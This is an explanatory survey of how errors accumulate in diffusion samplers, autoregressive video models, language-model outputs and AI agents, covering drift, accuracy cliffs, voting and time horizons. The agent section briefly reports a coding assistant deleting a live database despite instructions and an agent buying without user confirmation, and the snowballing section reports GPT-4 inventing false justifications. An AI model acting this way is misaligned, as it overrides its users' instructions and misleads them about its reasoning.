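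Liu and colleagues drop the part with J on the grounds that a well-trained network hardly reacts to small changes in its input. That is doubtful, because the network has to react to its input to tell noise from image. In the one-dimensional example from the section on diffusion theory, the ideal network is known, so both versions can be computed. For 50 equal steps that start at α = 0.005, an early error ends up multiplied by about 0.98 if J is included, and by about 14 if it is not. (The paper itself lists values of the first part between 0.92 and 0.98, although by its own formula that part is above 1 whenever noise falls.)

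Their correction does not depend much on this recursion. It estimates the new error as a fixed multiple of the network's output, with a separate multiple for each step and channel, and subtracts the estimated errors of the two latest steps. Quantizing SDXL, a large image generator, to 4 bits raised its FID from 16.6 to 20.6 at 50 steps. The correction lowered it to 18.1, so a large part of the error was predictable.

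Subtracting the errors of all previous steps, as the full formula prescribes, did slightly worse than no correction. The correction runs at every step, so the full sum subtracts the same early errors repeatedly, and the result therefore doesn't show that early errors fade.

### Whether more steps help or hurt

Diffusion researchers disagree about whether score error or discretization error matters more. Ning and colleagues found that a model trained with 1,000 steps usually produced its best images with 100 to 300. They explain this as a compromise between short steps, which fit the assumption that each step draws from a bell curve, and short chains, which accumulate fewer prediction errors.

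The error bounds for diffusion models suggest that taking more steps should help, since smaller steps shrink the discretization error and leave the score term unchanged. Quantized networks are a good test because they add a large error at each step. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a network with 4-bit weights and 6-bit activations improved from an FID of 39.07 with 100 steps to 34.65 with 250 (lower is better).

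Liu and colleagues argue that longer chains benefit more from correction because more error has built up, but their results only partly support this. They used peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) to measure how closely the quantized model's images match the original model's, with higher values meaning a closer match. On a fast version of SDXL, the correction raised PSNR by 0.2 with two steps, 0.3 with three and 0.9 with four. But on the ordinary SDXL with 50 steps, the gain was still only 0.9.

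Something other than the length of the chain may therefore explain Ning and colleagues' finding. A sampler with fewer steps also visits different noise levels, and a network estimates the score more accurately at some levels than at others. Fewer steps can also be enough once the network is robust to its own errors. On four datasets, their model trained with extra noise had a lower FID after 80 steps than the ordinary model had after 1,000.

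### How a video model continues its own output

Most video models denoise a whole clip at once, so each frame can influence every other frame until the end. The clip's length is fixed in advance, and viewers can't watch any of it until all of it is ready. NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen* describes the alternative, in which a model generates blocks of frames in order and keeps only a limited history. This allows live streaming, but the model can't go back and repair earlier frames.

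The model that Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied in *Clean Forcing* works as follows:

1. It starts a new chunk, three compressed frames covering about 0.75 seconds, as pure noise.
2. The network reads the noisy chunk, the text prompt and the stored history, which holds up to 21 compressed frames (about five seconds).
3. It predicts the direction from noise towards a clean picture, and the sampler moves the chunk a little way in that direction. This happens 20 times.
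4. The finished chunk joins the history, the oldest frames drop out, and the next chunk begins.

A 50-second video takes about 67 such rounds. Errors can build up within each chunk and from one chunk to the next. An error inside a chunk may still fade during the remaining denoising steps, but once the chunk is finished, its flaws affect every later chunk generated from it. The result, which researchers call drift, is that colours become too strong and textures and objects disappear, often within seconds.

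### Training on flawed histories

The remedies differ mainly in how they produce flawed histories for training. Diffusion Forcing (2024) gives each frame its own random noise level, so the model learns to continue from noisy frames. This requires no rollout, but random noise only roughly imitates drift. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) produces more realistic flaws by simulating the model's own errors on the history frames. The method needs no teacher model and can train a model from scratch.

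*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the model on real rollouts, in which it generates each frame from frames it has already generated. The loss then compares the results with what a larger, whole-clip model would be likely to generate. The two models need to produce similar kinds of video, but not the same video. Backwards Aggregation (Po and colleagues, 2025) retrains the model on reversed rollouts, which lead from degraded frames back to real ones.

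*Rolling Forcing* (2026) also changes the sampler. It denoises several frames together, with more noise on the later ones, so the model starts generating later frames before the earlier ones are final. It keeps the first frames in the history permanently as a reference and trains on the model's own output in separate windows. The resulting model streams videos several minutes long on one graphics processor.

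Clean Forcing leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on with 0.4% as many parameters. Wang, Shin and colleagues first gave the network the same noisy chunk twice, once with a clean history and once with a drifted one, and measured the difference between the predictions. About 95% of this difference stayed the same whatever random noise they had added to the chunk. A fixed correction can remove this part of the error because it does not depend on the noise.

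The add-on learns to make the model's predictions from the drifted history match those it would have made from the clean one. Training then repeats on rollouts generated with the add-on, following the idea of DAgger. Another loss term penalizes the damage a corrected chunk does to the next one.

The next table gives their measurements on 50-second videos for 128 prompts. The drift score is the visual quality of the first fifth of a video minus that of the whole video, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a higher score means quality falls more. The two figures for Backwards Aggregation come from its own paper, which used different prompts.

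| Model | Drift |
|---|---|
| Base model, lightly trained with Diffusion Forcing | +11.27 |
| Base model with noise added to its history in use | +12.05 |
| Clean Forcing, no real videos | +1.65 |
| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | −0.16 |
| Self Forcing | +1.08 |
| SkyReels-V2, Diffusion Forcing on a large scale | +1.00 |
| Backwards Aggregation, before and after | +7.34, then +3.57 |

The comparison between the base model and Clean Forcing is the most informative because both use the same network, prompts and starting noise. The add-on targets only the effect of a bad history, and it removed at least 85% of the measured drift, which suggests that exposure bias caused most of the drift in this model. Training first on rollouts without the add-on reduced drift to 4.77, and then training on the corrected model's own rollouts reduced it to 1.65. The correction therefore creates new kinds of history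 that the model also has to learn.

The results in the other rows have several possible causes. Self Forcing learned from a teacher with ten times as many parameters, and SkyReels-V2 had far more training. Light training with Diffusion Forcing did not prevent drift, but SkyReels-V2, which applies the same principle with more resources, drifted little. Adding noise to the history only during use did not help the base model.

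In Self Forcing's own model, the difference between predictions from clean and drifted histories was about ten times smaller than in the base model, as one would expect if training on rollouts had removed most of the exposure bias. Clean Forcing had little left to correct in this model and made the videos worse. Drift rose from 1.08 to 8.3, probably because small errors in the correction outweighed its benefit.

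A video can also have low drift because it barely moves. Ordinary additional training on clean clips made the base model's output almost static. Clean Forcing did not reduce motion, but its scenes tend to stay close to their opening frames. Wang, Shin and colleagues therefore measured drift in the half of the videos that moved furthest from their openings, and found 2.2 without real videos and −0.1 with them, so staying near the opening cannot explain most of the improvement. Human raters preferred the version with real videos to the base model in 93% of comparisons and to Self Forcing in 84%. They were nearly evenly split between it and SkyReels-V2.

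### Beyond the trained length

The base model, trained on clips of about five seconds, lost quality within the first 15 seconds of a 50-second video, while the corrected versions stayed stable to the end. The add-on had also trained only on short clips, of five to twelve seconds, so its benefit lasted for several times the length of its training clips. It learned a local rule for ignoring flaws in the recent history, and that rule does not depend on how many chunks came before.

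The content of the history matters as much as its length. Wang, Shin and colleagues tested several history settings on another model, Causal Forcing, which had trained with teacher forcing. On 16 prompts, its drift was 11.07 with a five-second history and 16.34 when it kept its entire history. The model had never trained on histories that long, and they also contained all of its earlier flaws. Drift fell to as little as 5.29 when the model kept only the first frames and the most recent ones. Early frames are the least damaged, so they give later chunks a better reference.

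Making the network larger did not eliminate exposure bias either. A version of the base model with ten times as many parameters drifted by 15.65 on 32 prompts, and the add-on reduced this to 0.97. The small and large models were tested on different numbers of prompts, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

### Quadratic or linear growth

*Clean Forcing* states that errors over K chunks compound to a total of order K²ε, where ε is the per-step error, and cites Ross and colleagues' work on imitation learning. *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of quality as the sum of the errors of all steps so far. Its bound on the K-th clip's KL divergence from real clips grows in proportion to K.

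These estimates are closer than they look because the quadratic one is for the total error of the whole video, while the linear one is for the error of a single short clip near its end. If the error of clip k is kε, the errors of K clips add up to about K²ε/2.

The remaining difference is how much damage one error can do. The quadratic estimate allows a single wrong step to ruin everything after it, and ε is the probability of such a step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead assume a sampler that adds random noise at every step, as in the standard theory for images, so a slightly wrong score only shifts the bell curve that the step samples from. They also assume that the average score error on true videos stays below the same limit for every chunk, that pixel values are bounded, and that the score changes at a limited rate. Under these assumptions, the KL divergences caused by the small shifts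 add up.

The error bound depends heavily on which measure is summed. If each chunk contributes a KL divergence of 0.001, the sum after 67 chunks is 0.067, which limits the total variation distance to 0.18. Converting each chunk's error to a total variation distance before summing would give 1.5, a useless bound because the distance can't exceed 1.

The linear bound doesn't directly cover the models in the table above that use a deterministic sampler, including the base model of Clean Forcing. Their small errors behave more like those in imitation learning with continuous actions, where error can grow faster than quadratically in the worst case. Both estimates are also upper limits, which assume that earlier errors never fade. Wang, Zhang and colleagues leave open how much degradation is unavoidable.

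Zhou, Li and Shen (2026), in *Condition Errors Refinement in Autoregressive Image Generation with Diffusion Loss*, reach the opposite conclusion for a related kind of generator that builds an image patch by patch, using a diffusion process to generate each patch from information about the previous ones. They argue that the influence of errors in this information decays exponentially, which corresponds to an amplification factor below 1. Whether chaining makes errors grow therefore depends on how a generator uses its history, and the video measurements show growth only for the models tested.

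### Forgotten history

A video model can also fail without any loss of picture quality. If the camera in a generated Minecraft scene turns to the sky and back, the model may show a different landscape, because the frames it can still access contain only sky. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measure this with conditional mutual information, which is how much information the older frames add about the next ones beyond what the frames the model can access already provide. They prove that giving the model more past frames never increases this quantity. They also prove that a model trained only on short clips has an error that no amount of such data can remove, because two different long videos can consist of the same short clips.

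One experiment used a maze game to test whether models could reproduce the colours and wall pictures of places seen earlier. A model that read 16 past frames succeeded in 52% of cases when the place had appeared within those frames, and in 3% when it had appeared 16 to 48 frames earlier. A model that read 112 past frames succeeded in 28% of the latter cases. Placing the old frames in front of the new ones worked best, while a method that let the network look them up through a separate attention layer never succeeded.

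The next table shows that, among models that compressed 48 past frames into a smaller memory, those with better memory degraded faster. Quality loss is the drop in PSNR, relative to the real continuation, between the first 16 generated frames and frames 48 to 64.

| Frames kept in memory | Places within 16 frames recalled, maze | Loss of quality, maze | Loss of quality, Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
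| 8 | 28% | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 36% | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 44% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 48 | 40% | 3.8 | 6.0 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model which takes more information from past frames also takes in more of their errors. Similarly, the Causal Forcing model kept scenes more consistent but drifted more when it used its entire history. PSNR cannot fully separate drift from inconsistency, since a sharp picture of the wrong place also scores badly. But the pattern suggests a design trade-off, because a short memory limits both how far errors travel and what the model can remember.

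### When a model's outputs become its targets

All of these methods use a model's outputs as inputs but take the training target from elsewhere: the noise that the researchers added, a real frame, another model's evaluation, or the prediction from a clean history. In the *Clean Forcing* experiments, training on rollouts removed 0% of the drift when the only objective was to match distributions, with no clean videos for comparison.

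Clean Forcing without real videos seems to be an exception, since its clean histories are clips from the same model. But the model makes these clips only once, and it makes them in whole-clip mode, where it does not have to continue its own chunks, so they are better than its rollouts. Adding 40 real clips still reduced drift from 1.65 to −0.16, though part of the gain may be because the real clips were longer than the generated ones.

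When each new model learns from the previous model's outputs as if they were real data, the quality and variety of the outputs can decline over many generations, which researchers call model collapse. For example, suppose a model learns the centre of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 from 100 examples, and each later model learns from 100 numbers generated by the one before it. Each generation moves the centre by about 0.1 in a random direction, with no real data to correct the error. After 100 generations, the centre is typically off by about 1.

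Suppose that 10 of the 100 examples in every generation are new real data. Each generation then inherits only 90% of the previous error, and the typical error in the centre levels off at about 0.23. This is the recursion for chain error from the first section, with whole models in place of steps. The amplification factor is 1 without fresh data and 0.9 with 10% fresh data.

Repeated training also narrows the distribution. If each model fits the width of the curve by maximum likelihood, the standard method, the variance shrinks by an average of 1% per generation, to 37% of its original value after 100 generations. Rare cases can disappear much sooner. A type of example that makes up 1% of the data is absent from 37% of samples of 100. If a model assigns no probability to a type missing from its training data, later generations cannot recover that type from its outputs. If each generation includes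 ten fresh examples, the type has about a 10% chance of returning each time.

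## Accuracy of language models as their outputs get longer

Tasks such as long addition have only one right answer, so researchers can count a language model's mistakes without judging its style. They can also lengthen the task without changing its rule. If each step failed independently with the same probability e, accuracy on a task of n steps would be (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially with length. Measured accuracy falls faster than that on some tasks and probably more slowly on others.

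### The accuracy cliff

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five leading models of 2025 three tasks of this kind:

- Letter replacement: the model replaces each letter with the next one in a fixed alphabet, and the last letter with the first. With the alphabet A to D, CADB becomes DBAC.
- Addition: the model adds two whole numbers with the same number of digits.
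- Multiplication of Pauli strings, which are sequences of the symbols I, X, Y and Z from quantum mechanics: a small table gives the product at each position, and the model must also keep track of one overall factor (1, i, −1 or −i).

Hou and colleagues disabled code execution and web access, put ten problems in each prompt and usually tested 100 problems per length. They counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. Accuracy stayed close to 100% on short problems and then collapsed on longer ones, a pattern they call the *accuracy cliff*. The table gives the length at which half the answers were right.

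| Model | Letters (alphabet of 13) | Digits in addition | Pauli symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 | not tested |

The earliest cliff came at a length of 7, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet. The ranking of the models depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 could add numbers more than three times as long as Grok 4 could, but its cliff for letters came at less than a third of Grok's length. The prompt format probably matters too. With ten problems per prompt, sums of 344 digits make a reply of more than 3,400 digits, so the cliffs might come later with one problem per prompt.

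Hou and colleagues fitted the curves with this law, where N is the length of one answer:

share of correct answers = exp(−β · N · α^(N−1))

The first parameter, β, is the error rate per position in very short answers. The second, α, is the factor by which that rate grows with each added position. α describes a whole answer of length N, whereas the amplification factor describes a single step. If α is 1, errors are independent and accuracy falls exponentially. The fitted values lie between 1.003 and 1.10, and even this small growth compounds over the whole length. The next table compares two curves that both fall to 50% accuracy at length 100.

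| Length | Independent errors | α = 1.02, β = 0.00098 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 96% |
| 50 | 71% | 88% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 150 | 35% | 6% |
| 200 | 25% | 0.004% |

The law that assumes independent errors fitted clearly worse on all 19 combinations of model and task. A simple measure of steepness is the increase in length over which accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, divided by the length at which it is 50%. Lower values mean a steeper fall. For independent errors the value is always 2, whatever the error rate. The measured curves gave values from 0.61 to 1.55, so accuracy fell much more steeply in some cases than in others.

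The data aren't enough to establish this particular law. Hou and colleagues tried three other two-parameter formulas, and one of them, the stretched exponential, fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves. Two parameters are enough to set where accuracy drops and how steeply. The formulas differ mostly at the ends of the curve, where almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, and testing 100 problems per length provides little information there. All four formulas place the drop at nearly the same length, with a typical spread of 6%.

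### Possible causes of the cliff

Hou and colleagues suggest that errors at different positions influence one another, and they model this with equations from the physics of disordered magnets. Their model produces a sudden drop in accuracy because it assumes that the influence between any two positions stays equally strong however long the answer is. Under the usual assumption in physics, that each influence weakens as positions are added, the sudden drop disappears. They therefore leave the mechanism open.

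Accuracy here is the probability that a whole answer is right, which equals the probability that its first symbol is right, times the probability that the second is right given a correct first one, and so on. Nothing a model writes after its first mistake affects this product, so mistakes in the written answer that lead to further mistakes can't cause the sharp drop in accuracy. The first mistake must instead become more likely, per position, in longer problems.

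Errors may become more likely in longer outputs because the model attends to the wrong position in a long string, because answers of that length are rare in its training data, or because errors build up in the reasoning it does before it answers. The size of the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) is an unlikely cause, because the sharp drops in accuracy come at a few hundred symbols or fewer and the windows hold 100,000 tokens or more.

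Newer models also show accuracy cliffs. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to count items. Claude Fable 5 returned the exact count at every length up to 317, apart from a few isolated slips, then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Across 294 fitted records, accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a span about a tenth of the length at which the cliff occurred, a sharper drop than in any of the curves of Hou and colleagues. Because the answer is a single number, the cliff must come from reading the items or keeping the running count, not from the length of the answer.

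*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) offers evidence that models confuse positions. Every model tested copied strings of zeros and ones less accurately as the strings grew from about 130 to 4,000 symbols. Accuracy also fell when the length stayed fixed but the string repeated the same short pattern more times. Repeats do not add steps, but they make it harder to tell which part of the string comes next.

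Long chains are not always difficult, however. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 models with downloadable weights on chains of simple "if A, then B" rules over random symbols. Most scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 rules, and many did so at 128. The weakest small model scored 70% at 128, with a confidence interval of 48% to 86%, which implies about 20 trials. A perfect score on 20 trials is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%, so the test can rule out an early collapse but not a slow decline.

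Error rates can also grow quickly with length while they are still small. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could work out which items were equivalent by linking several statements. The model was wrong in 0.04% of cases with three links and 0.78% with seven. If each link had the same independent chance of error, the rate at seven links would have been about 0.09%. Instead, the rate roughly doubled, on average, with each added link.

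### When only a few tokens carry the risk

Arbuzov and colleagues, by contrast, predict that accuracy declines more slowly than exponentially, because they expect errors mainly at a small set of key tokens. They estimate that these make up 5% to 10% of all tokens, based on two kinds of measurement. In one, about 9% of tokens in natural text became much easier to predict when the model could see distant context. In the other, researchers changed a model's decision by altering a well-chosen 5% to 10% of the tokens in its input. Neither measured where models make mistakes in their own output, so the link to error rates is an inference.

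The prediction also depends on how the number of key tokens grows with length. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, accuracy still falls exponentially, and a 1% error rate per key token leaves about 0.01% of 10,000-token texts error-free. If the number of key tokens equals the square root of the length, a 10,000-token text has only 100 of them, and 37% of such texts are error-free. If the number grows logarithmically, accuracy would fall only as a power of the length.

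Both patterns fit into one formula, the stretched exponential:

share of correct answers = exp(−(N/N₀)^γ)

When γ = 1, accuracy falls exponentially with output length. If the number of key tokens grows as the square root of length, γ = 1/2, while sudden drops in accuracy correspond to γ above 1. At ten times the length at which half the answers are right, 11% are right if γ = 1/2, 0.1% if γ = 1, and practically none if γ = 2.

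The value of γ can differ from task to task. In letter replacement, each output letter depends on a particular input letter, so every token is a key token. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument then implies an ordinary exponential decline in accuracy, and the measured decline is faster still because the error rate rises with length. In an essay, grammar and the preceding words determine most tokens, so a slow decline is plausible, but no one has yet measured one on a task that allows exact scoring.

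*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) also argues that the number of tokens is the wrong measure of length, and instead uses the number of facts a model has to combine. It reanalyses BABILong, a test in which models answer questions about facts scattered through long texts. Most models did well up to 4,000 tokens when the answer needed a single fact, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to combine several.

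Experiments with small networks also suggest that the type of dependence between steps matters. In *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, T5 and GPT-2, to predict a puzzle's next state from its current state and its goal, then ran the models on their own predictions. They trained on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7, and the harder test used sizes 8 to 10.

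In Block World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, T5 solved 97% of new puzzles at the sizes it was trained on, 84% at sizes 8 and 9, and 75% at size 10. GPT-2 solved 21% to 25% at the trained sizes and none beyond them. Neither model learned the other three puzzles, apart from trivial cases. Mannem and colleagues give two main reasons why the models did better on Block World. First, a legal move there depends only on the top block of a stack, while in River Crossing, where boats carry people over a river, a safety rule covers everyone at once. Second, Block World solutions grow in proportion to the size of the puzzle, while the number of moves grows with the square of the size in Checkers Jumping, which swaps two rows of pieces, and exponentially in the Tower of Hanoi, which moves stacked disks between pegs.

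Of these reasons, the type of rule is better supported. River Crossing solutions at the trained sizes average 3.5 moves, fewer than the 5.9 of Block World, yet both models failed every River Crossing puzzle, so long chains can't be the cause. The evidence from the Tower of Hanoi is weaker because there were only 42 puzzles at the trained sizes, perhaps too few to learn from.

### How one error leads to others

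After a mistake, the rest of a language model's answer can still be mostly right, or the model can make further errors. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the second case in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer immediately, such as whether a number is prime. The models began more than 95% of their replies with "yes" or "no", and when this was wrong they invented a justification. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, though their product is 9,685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

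Zhang and colleagues asked the models to check these false justifications in new conversations. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false, and GPT-4 87%. The models therefore often had the knowledge to avoid the second error, and made it because of the first. These figures may be somewhat too high, because every claim tested was false, so a model that tends to answer "no" would score well. Asking the models to reason before answering cut the error rates to between 0% and 30%, depending on the task. When the final answer was still wrong, about 95% of the replies contained false claims of the same kind.

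Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated the effect of earlier errors on later turns. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They replaced some of the model's earlier totals with wrong ones. They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

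When models answered without first reasoning, they made more new errors at turn 100 if their history contained more wrong totals. In the recursion for chain error, the fresh error d therefore grows with the error already present. Larger models handled long histories better and were almost perfect for 100 turns if all earlier totals were correct, but wrong totals affected them just as much as they affected smaller models. Deleting the earlier history reduced the effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports signs that agents' errors persist in a similar way after a wrong step.

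Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, resisted the planted errors. The Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Reasoning also let models do many more additions within one reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, could do no more than six.

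### Recovery from inserted errors

Reasoning models can still make mistakes inside the reasoning itself. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested whether nine models with downloadable weights could recover from them. The main test used 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve:

1. They cut a model's own correct reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
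2. They altered the last step, for example by adding a false mathematical fact, a wrong deduction or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia.
3. The same model continued from there eight times, and they counted it as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

Most models were robust on nearly all problems, whatever the alteration to their reasoning. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% robustness after five successive wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. The stronger QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it continued the small model's reasoning, but the small model was robust on only about 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

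Models usually began to recover from an alteration by expressing doubt, with words such as "wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. That share jumped after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewriting the reasoning to sound more confident, without changing its content, cut the share to about 7% and lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting false statements did. The rewriting seems to have removed a habit that the models needed for checking their work.

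When recovering from a wrong deduction, most models also wrote between 9% and 32% more than in their original reasoning, and one wrote almost five times as much.

These recovery rates are probably higher than in normal use, because every problem was within the model's ability and the correct steps before the alteration remained available. Another model wrote the false steps, so they may also have been easier to notice than a model's own mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) used a harder test, in which the reasoning began with a complete argument whose final answer was off by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell significantly, and the paper concludes that others have overestimated models' ability to correct themselves. Models have more trouble recovering from an error when it comes with a plausible argument and no correct work precedes it.

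Models have improved at finding errors. Von Recum and colleagues report results on a benchmark in which models must find the first wrong step in a solution. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it in 44% of cases, and the later reasoning model o3 found it in 91%.

### How checking changes the curve

Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and a check catches 90% of the wrong steps and never rejects a correct one. If the model retries each rejected step, the error rate falls to about 0.1% per step. The share of 100-step runs without errors rises from 37% to 90%, and the share of 1,000-step runs from almost zero to 36%. The share still falls exponentially with length, but runs can be about ten times as long before it falls to the same level.

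The timing of a check matters as much as its quality. If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a model whose finished answers are checked perfectly would need about 23,000 attempts, on average, to produce a correct run of 1,000 steps. If every step is instead checked perfectly and redone when wrong, the model generates only about 1% more steps than it would with no check.

A system can generate several candidates for each step and choose one. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (Gan, Liao and Liu, 2025) derives a condition under which this helps. With k candidates per step, the probability of choosing a correct one must exceed 1/k, or 20% for five candidates. But this condition comes from an upper bound that is accurate only if most candidates are wrong. If 90% of candidates are right, at least one of five almost always is, and choosing helps only if the choice is right more than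 90% of the time.

### Splitting the task and voting

Voting picks the most common of several answers instead of using a selector. If each answer is independently wrong 1% of the time, then at least two of three answers are wrong about 0.03% of the time. Taking the majority answer at each step raises the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error from almost zero to 74%, or to 99% with five answers per step. These figures are for the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same.

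Voting on complete runs of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate would not help, because hardly any two runs would be identical, so the task has to be split first. Splitting also helps without voting, because it keeps each piece below the length at which accuracy drops sharply. When Hou and colleagues divided Pauli strings into two pieces, the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right rose from about 80 to 136. Three pieces raised it to 155. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because, even when its answers for the pieces were right, it combined them correctly only 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

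Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the task of solving the Tower of Hanoi as finely as possible. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, where a model wrote out the whole solution, success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

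Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, for every move. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. They sampled answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other, and the system made all the moves without an error.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree, the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability

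1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.99, a lead of k = 3 reduces the error rate per step from one in 100 to about one in a million. That still gives about one expected error over a million steps, so a lead of four is necessary. The table gives the lead needed for a 95% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Single answers that are right | Lead needed | Average answers per step |
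|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.8% | 3 | 3.0 |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call covers several steps, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. With p = 0.99, calls of 100 steps cost about 2.7 times as much as single-step calls, and calls of 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much.

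The prompt contained the strategy, so the experiment tested only execution. A model with access to tools can write a short program that solves the puzzle. The result matters for tasks that no program can do but that people can divide into small steps with clear answers, and no one yet knows how many such tasks exist.

### Errors that samples share

The formula for voting requires that the right answer be the most likely one at every step. Suppose a model makes no errors on 999 steps and gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one. Its average error rate is only 0.06%, but a single run succeeds 40% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the success rate to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%, because a larger lead makes the most common answer, which is wrong at that step, more likely to win.

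Meyerson and colleagues found mild signs that errors were correlated. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both of two runs. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 shorter ones. The researchers discarded every answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and discarding the long answers removed many of the double errors.

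On Checkers Jumping, voting fails because the model's answers share the same errors. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again gave the models the strategy and asked for one move per call. Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. The table gives the share of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved. In the last column, the model also predicted eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, and the vote included predictions that started one move earlier.

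| Pieces of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model solved almost every puzzle of 288 moves but none of 255. A few hard positions that occur only in some sizes can explain this, but length alone can't. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. It made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves and more accurate on hard ones, so Pushkin and Abbé use it only where the first answers disagree.

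This rule can miss an error that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong move 90% of the time, all 15 first answers will be that move about one time in five, and the system will accept it without looking ahead. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so combining votes from several models might correct errors that one model repeats.

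## Success rates of AI agents on long tasks

An *AI agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It issues a command, such as running a program or changing a booking, reads the result and then chooses its next command. In most of the tasks discussed so far, the model got no feedback when a digit or a move was wrong. But an agent that writes faulty code may see a test fail and fix the code a few steps later, so each test or error message is another chance to recover.

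Agents cannot repair the damage from some actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. If one action in a thousand does permanent damage, about 18% of 200-action runs will include such an action, even if the agent repairs all its other mistakes.

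### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, a task length measured in human working time rather than in steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the figure doesn't measure how long the agent runs.

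METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that are self-contained and that a program can score. A task has to be one coherent piece of work, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
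3. The agent attempts each task about six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results.

The curve has two parameters for each agent, where t is the human time for a task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, it is about 1.2 hours.

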